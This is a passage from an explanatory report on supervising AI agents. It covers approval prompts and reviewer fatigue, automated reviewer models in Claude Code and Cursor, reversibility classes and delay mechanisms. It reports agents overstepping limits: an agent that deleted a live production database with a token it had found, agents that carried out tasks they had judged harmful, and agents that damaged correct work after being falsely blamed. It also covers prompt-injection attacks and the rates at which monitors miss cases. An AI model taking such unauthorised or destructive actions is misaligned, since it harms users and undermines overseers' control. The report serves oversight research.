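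Approval prompts do not restore everything the advice route offered. Like a spending mandate, a prompt gives little protection to someone who has been tricked into requesting a transfer. A person also sees only what the prompt displays. Before the PocketOS deletion, a prompt might have shown the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. A reader would have known the agent was about to delete something, but not that it was the live database.

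Products differ in which actions require approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Command-line tools for developers asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, while several browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

### How people supervise Claude Code

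The most detailed figures on how people use these prompts come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For agents that its customers built on Claude, it could analyse only single tool calls, such as one command or one web request, and it randomly sampled 998,481 of these.

Claude Code users can turn the prompts off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September.

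Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but the users who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those users must have averaged about five sessions a day. More cautious users may have given up or used the tool less. We also can't tell from the averages whether the people who turned the prompts off are the ones who interrupt the agent.

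In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls because privacy limits prevented staff from reading the data. When Anthropic checked a set by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. The true share is therefore probably below 73%. The measured share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler.

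A share of 0.8% is small, but agents make so many calls that it comes to about 8,000 in the sample alone. Suppose a firm's agents make 50,000 calls a day, of which 400 are irreversible. If one in a thousand irreversible calls is a mistake, the firm averages one mistake it cannot undo every two and a half days. The 73% is an average over all calls, including the harmless ones, so we can't tell from it how many of the irreversible calls a person would see first.

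The same figure is encouraging for prompt designers, because software that could reliably identify the irreversible actions would have to prompt a person for only 400 of the 50,000.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic cites the figure in discussing approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate could also mean that the agent mostly proposes sensible actions. Each of these invented reviewers answers 1,000 prompts and approves 93% of them.

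| Invented reviewer | Harmful proposals | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything, with an error-prone agent | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Refuses at random, with the same agent | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| Fairly careful, with a better agent | 10 | 6 | 64 |

An experiment with real people leads to a similar conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, for example by announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

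These participants approved only about 73% of all prompts because Yan had planted so much overreach. If one proposal in 100 had been overreach and they had behaved the same way, they would have approved about 94%, close to Anthropic's figure, while still stopping six in ten of the overreaching proposals. In practice, they would probably stop fewer, since it is hard to keep looking for a problem that almost never appears.

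Even the 59.6% is hard to interpret. Overreach is not always harmful, and 30 of the 34 participants in this group allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. They refused about 68% of the other overreaching actions. They also risked none of their own money or data and spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

### Signs that people stop reading

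Developers' own reports provide better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

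Developers who review their agents' code closely do not necessarily review approval prompts closely. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents than among those who had not (70% against 43%). Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers, and some of the approvals may have been reasonable, since a familiar command needs little study.

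Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were in a hurry. The paper warns against software that learns from past approvals what a user will allow, because those approvals may reflect habit rather than trust.

Some prompts also give people little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains. Citibank's reviewers similarly saw a warning that didn't include the amount.

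### How to test a reviewer

A direct way to check whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks occasionally show reviewers a wrong but harmless action, intercept it if they approve it, and record how many they catch. Banks would also track how long reviewers take to approve actions and how often they edit or reject them. If a bank finds from its logs that staff approve by reflex, it would have to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. The proposal is a draft and includes no results from any bank.

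In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they missed it, they still usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they checked properly would be a poor substitute for testing them with planted errors.

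Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time they spent repairing the errors they found. Short reading times are therefore more informative than long ones. Someone who approves a forty-line script in half a second cannot have read it, but someone who takes five minutes may have been doing something else.

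Planted errors might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Participants also caught more errors in the second half of the study, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, but either the feedback or practice could explain this.

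Making the agent's work easier to inspect may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Asking about fewer actions

If reviewers tire, extra prompts can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest and let the rest run. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not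 measure it in people, so a company cannot use the simulation to determine how many prompts are too many.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, decides when to ask for approval by sorting actions into three types. Some always need approval, some never do, and some may need it. A language model judges each action of the third type, which is necessary because a click can open a menu or buy a ticket. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who asks the agent to book a shuttle to work. The agent finds the booking page and fills in the details, but the employee enters the payment information and approves the booking.

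Magentic-UI also shows the user a plan and does not start until they accept it. Claude Code has a similar Plan Mode, which replaces many small approvals with a single large one. But a plan can't include steps the agent thinks of later. The PocketOS deletion was one such step, so a plan would have helped only if the software had asked for approval again when the agent departed from it.

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code uses a second model instead of a person to review the agent's riskier actions, such as running commands. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code asks the user to step in only after three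 blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In Anthropic's tests, this system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. For most users, the more relevant comparison is with their own attention late in a long session, which nobody seems to have measured.

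Cursor, the coding tool PocketOS was using, has since introduced a similar automatic reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but the improvement is hard to judge because the 7% figure counts chats rather than actions. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many harmful actions the reviewer allows, so the low interruption rate does not show that it catches them.

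Yan's experiment compared three ways of deciding when to ask. One group was asked to approve every action. A second was asked only about actions that a model had not already allowed. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
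| The participant, on every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the participant | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful here, although 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random.

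A gate on irreversible actions did much better in a September 2026 experiment, though the experiment tested agents more than human reviewers. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that was already correct and then falsely blamed it for a later problem. Without a safeguard, two models running in four agent programs damaged the work in 41.89% of runs, often by reversing or deleting something. The researchers then added a gate that held back destructive actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This cut the share to 11.91%, a fall of about 72%.

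The gate could open without the user, so the result does not isolate the benefit of asking a person. An unenforced written rule requiring the agent to present evidence first reduced the share almost as much, to 13.15%. Every accusation in the test was also false, so leaving the work alone was always right. The experiment therefore could not measure how often the gate would delay a deletion that someone needed.

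### Interrupting an agent at work

Anthropic argues in its usage study that governments should not require a person to approve every action. It expects such a rule to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, and thinks it matters more that people can see what an agent is doing and step in. Anthropic sells agents that this rule would make less convenient, but the argument has some force. A person who follows the whole task can notice that the agent has misunderstood it, even if each proposed action looks reasonable. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers gave this kind of misunderstanding as a reason for stepping in.

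Interrupting an agent stops only what it has not yet done. To stop PocketOS's agent, someone watching would have had to react before it sent its single request. Summer Yue was watching her agent and still lost control of her inbox for a time. Half of Claude Code's turns end within about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often find the work finished.

Most recorded interruptions also have little to do with preventing damage. Anthropic found that users most often stopped Claude to give it missing technical context or correct it (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm. But the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is mainly evidence that experienced users steer their agents, and only weak evidence that they would catch a disastrous command.

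Some products make it hard for a person to step in. At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could run on their own had no documented way to do either. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene after giving the agent a task.

Interrupting works best when the harm builds up over many steps, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. For a payment or a permanent deletion, a person has to approve the action before the agent takes it. An agent can use both methods in one task, editing files without asking but waiting for approval before it deletes a volume.

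### When the agent stops to ask

An agent may also pause on its own. Claude Code asks users for clarification more often than they interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that the company trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

Claude asks for approval before an action in only 11% of these pauses. More often (35%), it offers the user a choice between approaches. In another 12%, it asks for missing passwords or access. PocketOS's agent, which ran on a Claude model, used a token it had found instead of asking.

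An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for approval. If PocketOS's agent did assume that the deletion would affect only the test system, the same mistake also kept it from pausing to ask.

Agents sometimes carry out tasks they recognise as harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Asked whether a task should go ahead, agents that reasoned before answering said "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks. When given the tasks to perform, the same agents went through with 18–51% of the harms, and they had said "stop" to more than four in five of those. Making agents answer the question just before acting reduced the rate of harmful actions by only about 5 to 12 percentage points.

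The answer would be more useful if the agent could not ignore it. Software could ask the agent whether to proceed, hold the action whenever it answers "stop", and show a person the reason. People would have to handle some false alarms, because the agents also answered "stop" for 9–15% of the harmless tasks.

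## Delay and undo built into software

Software can also delay an action that no one, including the agent, has questioned. Two blockchain projects had such delays in their code when they were attacked. One delay gave people time to reverse the theft, but the other ended without anyone using it.

### The DAO, June 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether. On 17 June 2016, a thief used a flaw in the program to move about $60 million of the fund's ether into a separate fund, known as a child DAO. According to Fortune (2026), all the ether in existence was worth about $1.5 billion, so the thief took around 4% of it.

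People noticed the theft while it was still going on. The same day, Ethereum's creator posted a notice, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), explaining that the thief could not withdraw anything from the child DAO for about 27 days. Anyone who left the fund faced the same wait. The developers had deliberately made it hard to take money out, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), and turning a child DAO's holdings back into ether would take another 34 days.

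Ethereum's users needed much of that time. Buterin first proposed a freeze, in which new software would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. A week later, Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* on the "surprising amount of debate" it took to agree on anything so large. Two days before the freeze was due to start, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that attackers could use a flaw in the freeze to slow the whole network. The users turned to a full reversal instead.

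| Date in 2016 | Days since the theft | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | 0 | Buterin announces the theft and proposes a freeze |
| 28 June | 11 | Developers warn of a flaw in the freeze |
| About 14 July | 27 | The child DAO's holding period ends |
| 20 July | 33 | Ethereum's users reverse the theft |
| About 17 August | 61 | Earliest date the thief could have had the ether |

The 27-day wait alone would have ended about six days too soon, although people might have moved faster with a nearer deadline.

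Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide on the reversal. It depended on miners, whose computers ran the network, installing software that moved the ether to a refund program. About 85% of them were mining on the new version when Buterin (2016) announced the result in *Hard Fork Completed*. The software moved about 12 million ether, including money that volunteers had taken out of The DAO by the thief's method to protect it. Investors had already received 4.5 million ether. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) cited an online vote and the number of services that had switched as evidence of support.

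The undo was incomplete because a minority kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Critics felt the reversal involved conflicts of interest and compromised Ethereum's basic principles, according to Fortune (2016).

The wait also put honest investors at risk. Anyone who left The DAO had to keep their money in a child DAO with the same flaw, and needed at least seven days to replace its program with a safer one. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported that by 28 June the thief had joined some of these child DAOs and could attack them too.

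This rescue worked because the theft was large enough to threaten everyone who owned ether. Someone who had lost $600 could not have expected thousands of strangers to install new software.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk was a program on Ethereum that issued a stablecoin called Bean. People who deposited money in it could vote on changes to its code. A proposal had to be public for at least 24 hours before a large majority could pass it early.

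On 16 April 2022, two proposals, numbered 18 and 19, appeared on Beanstalk. Just over a day later, an attacker briefly borrowed more than $1 billion, used it to gain 67% of the votes and passed a proposal that sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) gives the time of the attack as about 12:24 UTC on 17 April and the loss to users as about $77 million. Some reports give a loss of $180 million, but that figure includes Beans, which lost most of their value after the attack.

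Beanstalk's three founders had seen the proposals. In a public call on the day of the theft, they said these were the first proposals that the development team had not known about in advance. They found this odd but "didn't think much of it," according to the notes Beanstalk published with the call. The published code of one proposal would have donated 250,000 Beans to Ukraine, and they assumed that the other was a duplicate.

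They paused Beanstalk and shut off voting as soon as they learned of the theft, so they evidently had the power to intervene and presumably could have used it a day earlier.

Beanstalk's founders were watching, but they didn't recognise the danger. Someone had to work out that a proposal was harmful before it had done anything. After the theft from The DAO, everyone already knew something had gone wrong by the time the wait began, and they only had to decide what to do.

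The wait also came at the wrong point. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* explains that the 24 hours ran before the vote and that the proposal took effect as soon as it passed. A day's wait after the vote would have given the founders a much clearer warning, because they would have seen that a stranger had suddenly won two-thirds of the votes with borrowed money.

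### Five classes of reversibility

A wait or an approval prompt on every action would make an AI agent tedious to use, so its software has to decide which actions need one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November preprint from the Singapore company Two Much Labs, proposes sorting actions by how well someone could undo them.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
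| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | Saving a new version of some code, which the agent can take back | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | A further step makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which may leave a trace after deletion | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
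| R4 | Nobody can undo it or make up for it | Sending a private document to an outsider | Never act without permission |

R1 is the most demanding claim because exact restoration requires three things. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or used the changed state in the meantime.

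An undo can fail on any one of these. Ethereum's ledger recorded who had owned the stolen ether, but no investor could restore that ownership alone. Similarly, PocketOS depended on Railway to restore its offsite backup. Even if a company takes a leaked customer list offline within a minute, the people who read it still know what they saw.

The accompanying software classifies an action by the tool the agent wants to use and the details of the request, because the same tool can do harmless and harmful things. If an action has several effects, the most serious one sets the class, and a tool the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. A company can lower the class of an action by saving the earlier state first. For example, the agent may edit a private file more freely if the system has just saved a copy. If the copy fails, the edit goes back to its stricter class.

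### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They placed 333 in R0. Of the other 203, which change something, 115 (57%) were in R4 and only 49 (24%) were in R1 or R2.

Anthropic's usage study, by contrast, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The two figures need not conflict because, besides using different definitions, Waghmare and Sufi count available tools, while Anthropic counted how often agents used them. An agent may read files a thousand times for each message it sends.

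Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels and assigned a class to 148 of them. His class matched the label in 75 cases (51%), was more serious in 67 and was less serious in six. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system suggested them.

The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which also lowered the overall match rate. If each class were weighted by its share of the 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match. Sufi agreed with 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels. Agreement was lowest for R1, which means that an agent can exactly restore what it changed, at only one of 31 labels. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count side effects. For instance, an agent can restore the old time of a meeting, but the guests may already have received an email about the new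 one.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their software would have asked a person for approval. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions, and in 29 of these Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that requires approval for any action that changes data. Over the 1,209 runs without an attack, their software would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

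The software caught 11 more attacks than the simpler rule and showed nine more prompts, but the improvement had little to do with undo. All 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent that has read private data could send it out in a web request. When the software treated such visits as ordinary reading, it caught 18 attacks, the same as the simpler rule. A prompt also stops an attack only if the person refuses, which the replay could not test. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind current ones.

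In this replay, saving copies of files removed only one prompt from the runs without an attack, because few of the recorded actions were private file edits that a copy could reverse.

### When restoring a file erases someone's work

Restoring a saved copy can erase later work, even if the copy is perfect. Suppose an agent wrongly rewrites the first paragraph of a shared report at 10:00, and the software has saved a copy from just before. At 10:30, a colleague corrects the third paragraph. At 11:00, the user notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy. This also removes the colleague's correction, but a test that compared the restored report with the version from before 10:00 would record a success, because the two are identical.

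Waghmare and Sufi tried this on four small test files, and restoring the whole copy erased the later work every time. A program can avoid this by first checking whether anyone has changed the file since the agent did. If someone has, the program leaves the file alone and refers the decision to a person. This protects the colleague's correction but leaves the agent's mistake in place for now.

A three-way merge can fix both. It compares the original, the agent's version and the current version:

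repaired file = original + (current version − agent's version)

The part in brackets is whatever the colleague changed after the agent had finished. Adding it to the original keeps the correction and drops the agent's rewrite. This worked on all four files when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the program could not determine which words to keep and left the decision to a person.

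Databases have the same problem. In another test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database again looked exactly as it had at the start.

The tests used small invented files, and nobody wrote to them during the repair. On a busy system, a new change could arrive between the check and the restoration. Later work also accumulates, so an undo that is safe after a minute may be destructive after two days, even if the copy is still perfect.

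### Can a better planner get around this?

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes a more general argument about the limits of undo when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. For example, an agent planning a party has already sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decides on an outdoor barbecue.

Zhai and colleagues describe what an agent must do to adapt when an earlier action conflicts with new instructions. If the agent only read something, there is nothing to undo. If the action was reversible, such as creating a file, the agent needs one undo step. If the agent can only compensate for the action, for instance by sending a correction or paying a cancellation fee, some loss is unavoidable. If the action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. They conclude that no better planner, prompt or model can change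 this, because the limit comes from the tools.

The proof takes a few lines because each case follows almost directly from the definitions. An irreversible action is defined as one that nobody can compensate for, so no planner can compensate for it. The result is correct, but it cannot be used to determine which real tools are irreversible, which is where Sufi's review found the most trouble.

The definitions are also slightly too loose to support the conclusion. Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible if compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive, but if it is only prohibitively expensive, the agent could still satisfy the new instructions at a very high cost. They also treat compensation as costly by definition, but their definition does not mention cost, and some hotel bookings are free to cancel.

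More importantly, the result covers only actions the agent has already taken. A good planner can't recover a payment that has settled, but it can pay the deposit last, choose a refundable ticket or ask about the guest list before sending any invitations. Zhai and colleagues themselves recommend postponing irreversible steps. Better planning before the agent acts can therefore prevent much of the harm.

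They go on to estimate how often an agent will face such costs. If *ρ* is the share of its tools that only read or are fully reversible, they expect a run of *n* steps to contain at least

(1 − *ρ*) × *n*

actions with an unavoidable cost. This holds only if the agent uses its other tools at least in proportion to their number. Suppose half of an agent's ten tools are irreversible, and it takes 100 steps, 98 of which are reading. The formula predicts at least 50 costly actions, but there are at most two.

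They also prove that an agent making repairs minimizes compensation costs and wasted work by going back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. They assume that going back further never reduces either. This is usually reasonable, though it could fail if cancelling a flight and hotel together costs less than cancelling the hotel alone.

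The proof also assumes that reversible steps never cause problems. But the party agent may have drafted a budget for an indoor venue before it sent the proposal. The rule would leave the draft in place, and the agent would have to notice by itself that the figures were wrong.

A bigger limitation is that the proof compares only different points to return to. Suppose the agent booked a photographer after sending the proposal, and the user still wants one. Zhai and colleagues' program would cancel the booking along with everything else the agent did after that point, perhaps for a fee, and then book a photographer again. Correcting the proposal and keeping the original booking would be cheaper, much as a merge removes only the agent's edit from a file.

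The experiment used simulated tools and 1,008 runs of the model DeepSeek-V3. Going back to the earliest conflict scored almost as well as starting over (3.07 against 3.17 out of five) and discarded 0.78 steps per run instead of 11.41.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that agents adapt worse when they have fewer reversible tools. When every tool was reversible or only read data, the agent scored 0.19 points lower than one that had known the final instructions from the start. The gap was 0.77 points when three-quarters of the tools were of these kinds, 0.68 when half were, and 0.44 when a quarter were. Having some tools whose effects it couldn't fully undo seems to have hurt the agent, but having more of them did not widen the gap. One likely reason is that the user always changed the instructions right after the first action that couldn't be fully undone, so the agent had rarely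 taken a second.

A company could also forbid actions that have no undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested software that refuses an action unless it can find a good enough way to reverse it. They ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models did better at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from zero to one, probably because the software blocked some of their mistakes. But the two strongest models lost more than 0.2 points in the shop. The rule also blocks correct actions when customers want something that nobody can undo. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the refusals prevented.

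### Trash folders, delayed messages and refunds

Zhai and colleagues give each action a fixed class, but in practice, whether an action can be undone often depends on how much time has passed. A deleted file may be recoverable for a month, and a hotel booking may be free to cancel until the day before the stay. Software can delay the point at which an action becomes permanent, though it can't make a permanent action reversible.

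| | Recoverable deletion | Delayed sending | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | The data | The secret, or the reader's time and trust | Some or all of the victim's loss |
| When someone must notice | Before the system erases the data, often days later | Before the message leaves, often within seconds | Afterwards, within any time limit for a claim |
| Main cost | Storage, and data that stays around | A wait for every recipient | A payment or correction for each mistake |
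| When it does harm | Someone needs the data gone | The message is urgent | People become careless because someone else pays |

With recoverable deletion, the system hides the data at once but erases it only after a set period. The problem is often visible during that period, as it was after the theft from The DAO, so the owner has a chance to fix it. Suppose half of all owners notice a loss within a day, half of the rest on the next day, and so on. A 48-hour period would then let 75% of them recover the data, and a 30-day period nearly all. Rarely used records are an exception, since nobody may look for them until the end of the year.

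Recoverable deletion gives much less protection if the agent can also empty the trash. An agent might delete old files because a disk is full, find that the disk is still full, and then erase them permanently to free the space. Only a person or a separate system should therefore be able to erase data before the recovery period ends.

As at Beanstalk, someone has to catch a delayed message before anything has visibly gone wrong. Many email programs can hold a message for a few seconds, which helps someone who presses "send" and immediately remembers a missing attachment. But someone whose agent wrote the message may not know it is about to be sent. If such people take a median of ten minutes to react, a 30-second delay would let only about 3% of them stop it. An hour's delay would be enough for nearly all of them, provided they look at the message and recognise the mistake.

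Delayed sending allows a message to be cancelled before any outsider has seen it, which leaves nothing to repair. No later step can achieve this. If a message has already disclosed a customer's medical details, for example, a correction cannot take them back.

Compensation doesn't hold anyone up. If an agent orders the wrong chair, the shop can take it back, and the buyer loses the postage and some time. The buyer pays that only when there has been a mistake, whereas a delay affects every message, including all the correct ones. A delay is worth having if

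*d* < *p* × *q* × *L*

where *d* is what the wait costs per message, *p* is the share of messages that contain a serious mistake, *q* is the share of those mistakes that someone catches during the wait, and *L* is the harm that catching one prevents. With invented figures of one mistake in 500 messages, half of them caught and £200 of harm from each, the right side is 20p. An hour's wait might easily cost less than that for a monthly newsletter and far more for a reply to a customer who is standing at a locked door.

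If nobody checks the messages, *q* is zero and the delay slows them down with no benefit. If compensation could make up for most of the harm cheaply, *L* is small, and it may be better to send the message at once and correct the occasional mistake. The formula is least useful for rare disasters, where nobody knows *p* and one case could cost more than the firm can pay.

Sometimes the wait is the main danger. If an agent discovers that it has published a customer's address, leaving the page online for another hour in case someone objects to its removal would expose the address for longer. The system can hide the page immediately and keep a private copy, so that the owner can restore it if the agent was wrong. Keeping the copy creates another problem, since the customer may have a right to have the address erased.

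Delaying defensive actions can also cause harm. If a thief has an agent's password, a 24-hour wait before the owner can cancel it gives the thief a day to use it. The software can let a person cancel a password, freeze an account or lower a spending limit at once, and impose the wait only on new access and higher limits. An attacker could use these immediate controls to lock out the owner, which might be serious for a hospital or a shop on its busiest day, so the owner also needs a quick way to prove who they are and lift a false freeze.
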